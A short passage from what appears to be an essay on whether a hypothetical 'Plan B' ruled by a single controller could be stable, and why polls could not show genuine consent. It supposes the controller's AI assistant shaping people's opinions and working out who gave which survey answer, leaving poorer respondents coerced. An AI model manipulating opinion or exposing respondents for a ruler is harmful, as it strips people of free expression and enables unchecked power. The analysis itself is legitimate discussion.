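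A survey today could show how many people share her attitude, but not whether Plan B would be stable, because the respondents didn't grow up under it. A survey taken after 30 years of Plan B would reach people who had, but the controller's assistant might have shaped their opinions, and they might be afraid to answer honestly. In its discussion of secret ballots, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that pressure on voters probably falls hardest on the least advantaged, who depend most on others. The same would be true of a poll if the controller's AI could work out who gave which answer. If 90% of the poorest fifth then said they approved of him, nobody could tell how many said so to protect their $100,000.
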